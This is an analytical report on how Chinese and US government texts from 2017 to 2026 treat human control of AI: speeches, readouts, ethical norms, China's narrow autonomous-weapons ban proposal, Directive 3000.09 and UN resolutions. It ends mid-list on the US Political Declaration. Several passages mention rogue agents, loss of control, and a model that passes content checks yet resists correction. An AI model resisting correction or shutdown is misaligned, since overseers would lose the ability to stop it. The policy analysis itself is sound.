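# Chinese government statements on human control of advanced AI, compared with US positions on AI governance

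## What the two governments' statements are and what "human control" can mean

China and the United States have the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and their governments take different public positions on how to control the technology. Chinese President Xi Jinping asks both countries to keep AI under human control. President Donald Trump's administration has agreed to talk with China about the risks but refuses limits on AI development and rejects international regulation.

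Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi made his appeal at the White House two days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Trump's case for unfettered development with Xi's apparent openness to some boundaries, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew much the same contrast in its headline that November. The contrast is real, but it rests on a few short phrases from texts that are binding to very different degrees, and "human control" has at least four meanings in official use.

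### Kinds of official text

A leader's speech creates no legal duty, but it has force because of the speaker's authority over officials. In China that authority works partly through fixed phrases. The American research institute RAND describes the *tifa* (提法), a formula that Communist Party media repeat verbatim because a change of wording would count as a change in the political judgement behind it. A tifa has to trace back to party leaders or institutions and appear in party documents, however often a speaker repeats it. Xi's White House wording has some of these features. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) shows that Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who also sits on the party's Political Bureau, used nearly the same words to two American visitors a month later. This is good evidence that senior officials treat the wording as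 settled, but weaker evidence that the party has adopted it as a tifa.

An American president's speech can also serve as an instruction to officials. Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) that Trump used his UN speech to give AI a new official name, "super intelligence", which US documents will use.

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not necessarily approved. China's foreign ministry published one on the September talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). According to this readout, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, as Stan noted in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The quotation is therefore solid evidence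 of what the Chinese government wanted on the record, but only moderate evidence of what Trump said. Brookings, a Washington research institute, similarly noted about Chinese readouts of an American secretary of state's visit in 2023 that Chinese officials write them partly to convey their positions and expectations to Washington and everyone else.

A topic's absence from a government's summary of a meeting proves little. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House summary mentioned Chinese investment, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which the Chinese summary left out. Semafor pointed out that the Chinese summary included a stark warning over Taiwan that the American one did not.

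After a summit, American officials also issue fact sheets, and Chinese officials issue lists of outcomes. These record what each government believes it obtained and are written with the home audience in mind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), for example, opens with "Delivering for Americans". One side's list can include more than the other side accepts. The White House announced after the May summit that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, but China had not confirmed that figure when Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the two accounts. Matching announcements are better evidence because they don't rely on one government's word. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, and Chinese state media confirmed it the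 next day, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported the agreement.

Wording matters even where the two governments' lists cover the same item. In *After Obama and Xi meet, their governments tell different stories*, Graham Webster, a China specialist at Yale, compared the American fact sheet and the Chinese list from Barack Obama's last presidential visit to China in 2016. The fact sheet called the two presidents' earlier statements on hacking "commitments", while the Chinese list called them a "consensus" (共识). The Chinese list used the ordinary Chinese word for commitment (承诺) dozens of times elsewhere, so translation does not explain the difference. Chinese diplomats still use the looser word. In July 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, offered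 to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

The two governments can also use the same words to mean different things. In May 2026 both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", but Wang Yi said the phrase included respect for China's "core interests" and for each side's path of development. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that this meaning was much broader than the American one.

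A joint statement is a single text that both governments have approved, which avoids the problem of rival accounts, but it need not create a legal obligation. Governments use such statements to announce the results of talks, state common positions or make political commitments, and the parties' intent, rather than the title, determines whether the text is legally binding, according to an archived State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, too, the parties to an international agreement must intend it to be legally binding and not merely to have political effect. The U.S. government's *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice* explains that American drafters signal this intention with a few reserved words, chiefly "shall" and "agree". Journalists do not follow this convention,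 so a headline that two countries "agreed" on something does not show whether they are legally bound.

The president can make a non-binding arrangement without Congress. Under a 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act, the secretary of state must afterwards send Congress the text of any such arrangement that could significantly affect foreign policy, and the State Department must publish most of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the duty does not cover arrangements that rest on defence or intelligence authorities, and the act does not explicitly require officials to write down an oral understanding. Both gaps matter for AI because the two governments' most sensitive understandings may be military or purely oral.

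Governments use position papers, often before UN negotiations, to present their own side and set out what they would like other states to accept. The papers are political commitments at most.

Within each country, only law compels AI developers. American law on AI comes from statutes, agency regulations and, for federal agencies, executive orders. Chinese titles are harder to interpret, because foreign readers can't easily tell a document's legal rank from words like "measures", "provisions" and "opinions". The Law Library of Congress (2014) advises checking which body issued a document rather than relying on its title, and names three of the classes in China's Law on Legislation: laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules.

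### Who speaks for each government

In China, the president sets the official position. The premier heads the government and has presented Chinese proposals on AI to foreign audiences. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces many of the rules for AI services.

US positions often appear first in the president's speeches and social media posts. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy helps draft AI policy, the Treasury has led economic talks with China, and the Commerce Department administers export controls on advanced chips. The defence department sets the rules for military AI. Trump has also given the Justice Department a role, calling it "our guardrail" in a post that Stan quoted from the morning of the September talks.

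### Four meanings of "human control"

António Guterres, then UN secretary-general, warned the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that people were handing power to machines. According to Xinhua, his two examples were AI agents "going rogue" and lethal autonomous weapons. These involve different failures of control. An autonomous weapon may do exactly what its designers intended, but it is objectionable because no person decided to kill. With a rogue agent, the problem is how to stop a system that is doing something nobody wanted.

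**People decide on the use of weapons.** This is the oldest meaning of "human control" in diplomacy, but diplomatic efforts on it differ in scope. The State Department (2023) distinguished UN expert talks, which deal with autonomous weapons and the laws of war, from an American declaration on the military use of AI in general. The declaration consists of non-binding guidelines and builds on the defence department's existing policy.

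AI researchers usually use "human control" to mean that **people can correct or stop a model**. The opposite is *loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. In a September 2026 brief on loss of control, a UN scientific panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Discussion of the danger centres on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on *superintelligence*, which in technical use usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

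Trump's renaming of AI makes the word "superintelligence" easy to misread. According to Borenstein's transcription, he said in the same speech that "superintelligence is no exception" to the rule that new technologies bring challenges. A specialist who saw only that phrase would think he meant machines smarter than any person. He meant AI in general, so his refusal to let a global body control "super intelligence" also covers ordinary chatbots.

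**The state controls the technology and its content.** In this sense, a chatbot that produces forbidden political text is out of control, even if its engineers can switch it off at any time. More worryingly, a model could pass every content check and still resist correction. Censorship rules, which are prominent in Chinese regulation, are therefore poor evidence of control in the technical sense.

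**A country controls its own supply chain.** The standard phrase in Chinese industrial policy is 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which means that the country should use chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. China's complaints about American restrictions on semiconductor exports, which The Business Times mentioned in its account of the summit, concern this kind of control. The threat comes from another state rather than from the AI's behaviour.

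### The Chinese vocabulary

| Term | Literal translation | Usual official English |
|---|---|---|
| 可控 (*kekong*) | can be controlled | controllable |
| 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*) | take people as the root | people-centred |
| 智能向善 (*zhineng xiang shan*) | intelligence towards goodness | AI for good |
| 管控 (*guankong*) | manage and control | manage, govern |
| 受控于人 (*shoukong yu ren*) | subject to control by people | under human control |

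可控 ("controllable") is the usual policy word, most often in the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". It doesn't specify who has control, so an engineer, a censor and a procurement official can all use it and mean different things, which is one reason it has lasted. 受控于人 ("under human control"), the phrase Xi chose for the White House, is more definite because 人 means people or human beings, but it doesn't specify which people.

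Chinese leaders used the phrase 以人为本 ("people-centered") for social and economic policy in the 2000s, before it was applied to AI. Together with 智能向善 ("AI for good"), it expresses the aim that AI should benefit people. This aim is different from human control, because a system could benefit people even if no one could stop it, and someone could use a fully controllable system to do great harm. The two can look like one demand because Chinese texts pair them so regularly.

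### Reading one sentence closely

Xi spoke about control of AI at the White House arrival ceremony on 24 September, and the full Chinese text of his speech is public (*习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）*, 2026). In close translation, he said that China and the United States are both major AI countries, and that they have the ability and also the duty to develop AI well and to manage and control it well, so that AI's development always stays subject to control by people and brings benefit to the public. The key clause is the last one, 确保人工智能发展始终受控于人、造福于民.

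The statement names only the two countries as the ones who must act. It does not mention other states or companies, although companies build the models and would have to build any means of stopping them. The official English accounts of the talks that followed the ceremony differ on who must act. In the foreign ministry's version, AI "must be kept under human control", with no actor named, whereas Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) has "the two sides" maintaining that control.

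Xi said they must develop AI well (发展好) and manage and control it well (管控好). Xinhua translates this as "develop and manage AI for good", which turns "well" into a moral purpose and drops the control half of 管控. Its translation of Wang Yi in October, "develop and govern" AI "well", is closer to Xi's Chinese. The sentence doesn't mention a concrete act, such as a safety test, an off switch or a pause, in either language. Development comes first, and Xi did not ask anyone to slow down. This slightly supports Trump's post of that morning, in which he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, but a call to manage and control AI is hard to reconcile with leaving it alone.

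The text refers only to 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). It sets no capability threshold, doesn't mention frontier models, and doesn't distinguish between civilian and military use. It also describes keeping AI's *development* under control, while the foreign ministry's readout describes keeping AI itself under control. A government could claim to control development through planning and permits, which is state control of the technology. Control of AI itself is closer to the researchers' question of whether people can stop a running model, though the readout doesn't settle that question either.

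Nobody could check compliance with the sentence as it stands, because it includes no test, deadline or inspector. A government could claim to comply immediately. A checkable version might require developers of models above a stated size to show outside testers that operators can halt the models, and require each government to share the results with the other. Wang Yi moved a step in that direction on 23 October, when he called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", but the remarks Xinhua reported contain no example of one.

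## 2017 to 2022: China asks for controllable AI and the US asks for human judgment over weapons

Xi's White House sentence followed nine years of official Chinese statements on controlling AI. Between 2017 and 2022, those statements moved from a general promise of "controllable" AI development to a demand that AI always stay under human control. In the same years, American officials wrote about the human role mainly in the use of weapons, and they preferred the word "judgment" to "control".

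### From controllable development to human control

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan is mainly industrial, and its goal is to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A paragraph on the uncertainties of AI, such as lost jobs, violations of privacy and strains on international relations, ends with the State Council's aim to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" while "vigorously developing" it. The quoted wording is from the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

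A later part of the plan gives some detail on control, calling for an early-warning mechanism for AI security, supervision of both the design and the application of AI, and systematic testing. The State Council was worried about employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan lists "robot alienation", which suggests machines departing from their makers' purposes, among the problems that countries should study together, but it doesn't ask for a means of stopping such a machine. The State Council also wanted AI to support military command and decision-making, so "controllable" did not mean keeping AI away from the armed forces.

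Xi took up the formula on 31 October 2018, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. He told its members to "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Xinhua report. ("Safe" and "secure" are translators' different choices for the same word, 安全.) This gave the formula the party leader's authority, and such sessions serve partly to send signals to lower officials. Xi also applied "controllable" to AI itself, whereas the 2017 clause applied it to AI's development. In the same speech he said he wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", meaning control of the supply chain. He returned to that subject at the Politburo's next session on AI, in April 2025, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

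In June 2019 a state expert committee issued eight governance principles. Under the fifth, AI systems "should continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and gradually become auditable and traceable (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019). This was the first of these texts to treat controllability as one of several technical properties that engineers could work on. But "continuously" and "gradually" set no minimum, so a developer could comply while its systems remained hard to control. The eighth principle called for research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI".

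In DigiChina's translation, the committee asks for the capability to assess and *manage* AI security, while the version China Daily published, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "assessment and control capacities". Both probably translate 管控, which combines "manage" and "control". Xinhua's English version of Xi's 2026 speech left out the "control" part of the same word.

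The same committee went much further in its Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021. The control clause in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) is "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Before it come four things that humans must have:

- full power to make their own decisions
- the right to accept or reject a service that AI provides
- the right to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time
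- the right to stop an AI system's operation at any time

CSET's translation uses "terminate" for the last of these, but the Chinese text has 中止, which means "suspend". Even "suspend" is much more specific than "controllable", because a tester could check whether the system halts when someone tries to halt it. The norms also make humans ultimately responsible and ask suppliers to be ready to help others lawfully intervene in a system.

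The text is less clear about who holds these rights, which it assigns to 人类 ("humans" or "humankind"). An ordinary user can refuse a chatbot or close the window but cannot suspend a model running on a company's servers, so the fourth right presumably belongs to someone else, perhaps the operator or a regulator. The committee that issued the norms also interprets them, and according to CSET's introduction, they specify no method of enforcement and no punishment. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* connected the norms' emphasis on user rights with Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies, so fear of uncontrollable machines was probably not the only motive.

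Chinese diplomats brought the wording abroad a year later, in November 2022. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* called on all governments to require that developers "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". This made developers responsible for human control and governments responsible for enforcing it, while Xi's sentence of 2026 mentions neither. The paper also paired human control with the "people-centered" approach and "AI for good", and opposed "exclusive groups" and the obstruction of other countries' technology. It already contained most of the vocabulary that Xi would later use at the White House.

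### China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons

China had been using the language of human control in arms talks for longer. In December 2016 it told a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. On 13 April 2018 its delegation told the treaty's group of governmental experts on these weapons that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous ones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban, but noted that China, when asked, had confirmed that its call was "limited to use only". Such a ban would still let countries develop, build and stockpile the weapons. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons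 Systems* that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the delegation's statement.

In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI in general, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The paper states that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that humans should be able to suspend them at any time, much like the domestic norms from three months earlier. In it, China also asks major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and all countries to show restraint in research. China still cited the paper as its position in a UN document (China, 2025).

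The most exact statement came in 2022. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Chinese diplomats proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. They gave five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, nearly identical to those in a Chinese paper of April 2018:

1. Lethality. The weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload. A weapon that disables people without killing them falls outside the definition.
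2. Autonomy. Most people would take this to mean that the machine picks its own targets. China's definition is far narrower: humans neither intervene nor exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task". If an operator has a role at any stage, the weapon does not qualify.
3. Impossibility of termination. Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A working off switch is enough to take it out of the category.
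4. Indiscriminate killing. The weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone that attacks only what its software classifies as a tank or a soldier would escape, arguably even if the software made many mistakes.
5. Evolution. The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond human expectations. A weapon whose software engineers fixed before launch does not do this.

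The paper proposes a legal ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A drone that hunted without any human involvement, could not be recalled and killed everyone it found would still fall outside the ban if it ran on fixed software, because it would meet only four of the criteria. At the July 2022 session, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it might leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons. According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, China insisted that the five features "cannot be singled out and must be taken together" and so saw no problem with including lethality. That answer confirms that the ban would cover only weapons with all five features.

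Kania had made the main criticism in 2018, when China first listed these traits. She argued that a ban on weapons with all of these traits could be merely symbolic, while implicitly legitimising highly autonomous weapons that lacked one of them. A failsafe for shutting a weapon down would exempt it, as would even limited human involvement combined with an ability to tell targets apart. She contrasted the list with the Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary, which defines an AI weapon simply as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

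Two further points support Kania's view. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so using a weapon that met the fourth criterion would be unlawful even without a new treaty. China would also give up little of military value, because a commander has no obvious use for a weapon that cannot be stopped and does things nobody expected. Kania thought the Chinese military in particular would want to keep its weapons controllable because of its culture of centralised command.

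China defended the narrow ban in its working paper. It argued that an attack consists of several steps, from observation to action, and that autonomy at some of them need not make a weapon indiscriminate. General prohibitions, in its view, could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to peaceful technology. China also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and it proposed rules for "acceptable" weapons, which fall outside the ban. These may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war, stay under human control and allow humans to suspend them at any time.

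This is a fair argument against banning all autonomy, but it doesn't justify requiring all five features for a ban. A ban on any weapon that nobody can stop would still allow ordinary air defences. Under China's definitions, a weapon that cannot be suspended but does distinguish between targets is neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable", and the paper doesn't explain what should happen to it. Each country would decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons. China's papers therefore call for human control in broad terms, but China proposed to make only a very small part of it legally binding.

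### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US rejected a ban and relied on an internal order, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further human action, according to a department announcement reprinted by DefenceTalk (*Pentagon*, 2012). This definition covers far more weapons than China's because it includes weapons even if they can be switched off or can tell targets apart. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 with its core unchanged (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023), so the new text is also a good guide to US policy in 2022.

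The central rule requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single system. A commander could exercise this judgment without manually controlling the weapon, for example by deciding to launch it into a particular area for a particular period and letting it find its own target. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous clause from 2012 without clarifying it.

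The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also incorporates a 2020 ethical principle that the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". China's demand that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time is similar, though the American principle applies to systems that have already shown unintended behavior.

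Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, in addition to the ordinary weapons reviews:

| Stage | Who must approve under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

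The earlier version required approval from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, not the vice chairman (Congressional Research Service, 2022). For autonomous weapons, the largest exemption from the senior review covers defensive systems that an operator supervises and that shoot at objects, not people, such as a ship's defence against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or mines. Early laboratory work and field experiments need no approval, and the deputy secretary of defence may waive either review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

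American policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which notes that news reports often get this wrong. If the officials in the table approve, the military may build and use a weapon that selects and kills people without further human input. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic observed that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to domestic law enforcement.

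The US promoted a similar approach at the UN, where it led a group of countries proposing principles and good practices. Reaching Critical Will (2022) reported that these included a requirement that people make certain judgements "in good faith" on the information they have. When Switzerland objected that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them, the US delegation replied that non-binding texts had previously helped develop the laws of war.

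### The difference at the end of 2022

China favoured a treaty and the US opposed one, but their weapons policies differed less in practice than this suggests. China's proposal would have let countries decide for themselves about nearly every realistic weapon, while US policy left all such decisions to them. The US had published much more about how it would decide, including which officials must sign off.

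The two governments differed more widely over which AI they wanted people to control. China's 2021 norms cover everyone who researches, supplies or uses AI, and its November 2022 paper extended the same demand to developers in every country. That wording covers a commercial chatbot, but Directive 3000.09 does not, because it excludes any system that is not a weapon. Even the broader US ethical principle of 2020 applies only to the defence department's own AI. China had a general principle of human control with no penalties, while the US had a detailed procedure for one use of AI. The two governments' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and their November 2026 military understanding both concerned the use of force, on which each already had its own wording.

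## 2023 and 2024: Joint commitments under Xi and Biden

In 2023 and 2024, China and the United States endorsed several of the same texts on AI and held one round of official talks. Most of these texts commit the two governments only to cooperate. The governments explicitly agreed on human control only once, at Lima in November 2024, and only for the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's own October 2023 proposal was far broader.

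### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). On 23 October, Zhang, China's UN ambassador, asked the secretary-general to circulate the text as a General Assembly document (*Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Like China's earlier position papers, the initiative has no signatories and creates no duties.

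The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven proposals. The first is a "people-centered approach", under which AI should increase human wellbeing. The second, on sovereignty, says that suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". Control here means a state's power over technology and content. The third, "AI for good", covers misuse by terrorists and criminals, and asks major countries in particular to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI.

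The fourth calls for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The initiative doesn't name the United States, but American controls on chip exports are the obvious target.

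The next proposal, the fifth, says that organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The same paragraph calls for testing according to levels of risk. The proposal is close to the technical meaning of control, and it puts the duty on developers. It is weaker than China's 2021 ethical norms in that it doesn't include a right to stop a system.

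Five shorter proposals follow, on privacy law, discrimination, ethics reviews, decision-making by consensus, and the use of AI tools to govern AI. The initiative's final proposal calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The initiative does not describe what the institution would do.

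The safety proposals and the proposals against containment therefore come together. Neither is formally a condition of the other, but a government that endorsed the whole initiative would endorse both, and Washington could hardly do that without condemning its own export controls. One tactical reading is that China uses widely acceptable safety language to win support for its trade complaint. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador in 2024, gave a more substantive reason for connecting the two subjects. He argued that American restrictions would "divide the world" in its AI standards and rules, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Biden administration answered that its controls covered only a very small, high-end part of trade with China, and that it would not let such technology be used against the US or its allies. Biden's national security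 adviser, Jake Sullivan, repeated this in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

### Bletchley and the two UN resolutions

When China endorsed texts that others had drafted, it did not insist that they include all of its positions. Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union backed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mentions the digital divide but contains no complaint about export controls or exclusive groups.

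The declaration is about frontier models. It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Of the texts that both governments backed in these two years, this one comes closest to what researchers mean by loss of control. The signatories resolved to:

- identify AI safety risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them
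- develop risk-based policies in their own countries, "collaborating as appropriate"
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- meet again in 2024

These are light commitments. The declaration lets each country choose an approach that suits its circumstances and laws, so both Biden's October 2023 executive order and China's 2024 AI safety framework would qualify. It assigns developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing, but the signatories promised only to encourage them to be open about their plans. The declaration does not require any test or set a level of danger at which anyone must stop.

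The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. China did not help introduce the draft ten days earlier, but it had become a co-sponsor by the time of adoption. The resolution applies only to non-military AI. Most of its operative paragraphs "encourage" states to take steps such as testing systems for risks before deployment. The firmest paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law.

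The US-led UN General Assembly resolution of 2024 also mentions "human oversight", giving as examples the review of automated decisions, human alternatives to them, and redress for people they harm. These measures would help someone whose benefit claim an algorithm had rejected, but they have little to do with shutting down a model that resists. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that all 193 members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". But *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution creates no rules and proposes no form of international AI governance.

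China led the next resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support and more than 140 sponsors. It is also non-binding and limited to non-military AI, and it does not mention human control. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, research and infrastructure, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government has to hand anything over.

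Parts of China's initiative survived in softer form. The ban on "unilateral coercive measures" became a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The adopted text supported a central role for the UN in international development cooperation, which is much less than an institution to govern AI. These changes presumably helped the United States to join, but they left the meaning of the wording unsettled. On the day of adoption, Fu told reporters that a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Biden administration had backed that phrase and evidently saw no conflict with its restrictions.

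### Woodside and the Geneva talks

Biden and Xi first agreed to government talks on AI on 15 November 2023, when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through these talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) includes "China-U.S. government talks on AI" in a list of areas for dialogue and cooperation, without mentioning risk or safety. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". In a commentary that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI agreement modest and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear.

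It took six months to arrange. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting State Department envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Also represented | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry; the state planning commission; the internet regulator; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |

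Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry as a participant, so the talks were poorly suited to addressing military AI. China sent officials from the agencies that write its domestic AI rules, but a regional diplomat led the delegation.

The two readouts have little substance in common. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gives the subject as "AI risk and safety". The US side stressed "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, covers global governance as well as risk. China repeated its "people-centred" and "AI for good" principles, asked for the UN to play the leading role, and protested sternly at US restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither readout mentions human control,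 and its absence from the Chinese one is surprising because Xi had made it part of his initiative only seven months before.

Geopolitechs summed up the result of the talks as "no agreement or material outcome". The day before the talks, Capelouto (2024) reported in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* that officials and experts did not foresee pledges of cooperation. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quoted Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, who proposed judging the talks instead by whether they would continue.

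By that test Geneva failed, because no second round followed while Biden was in office. The readouts suggest, but can't prove, that the two sides' different aims were the reason. The Americans wanted to discuss dangers from AI. The Chinese also wanted to discuss American restrictions, which the Biden administration treated as a national security matter and would not trade for dialogue. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, warned that the state of relations would affect any later talks and highlighted the Chinese protest. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition. The Treasury announced its investment rule in June, and the American election took up the autumn. Officials of the two governments must still have discussed AI in some form, because by November they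 had a sentence on nuclear weapons ready for their presidents.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

That sentence had a longer history in talks on military AI. In February 2023, the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. China and the United States both endorsed its "call to action", which was not legally binding. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reported that the signatories agreed to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining "international security, stability and accountability".

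At the same summit the United States proposed its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version asked states to keep people involved in, and in control of, every step "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. No other country publicly signed it. The Biden administration negotiated a revised version, released in November 2023, which dropped the nuclear clause because of objections from states without nuclear weapons, not from China. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many prospective signatories did not want to seem to legitimise nuclear weapons by regulating them.

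What remained resembles the Pentagon's own policy. According to the copy in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), endorsing states should:

- review the legality of their military AI and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses
- train personnel to understand a system's limits, so that they don't trust it automatically
- test systems throughout their working lives
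- have safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour
- publish their commitment and "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out

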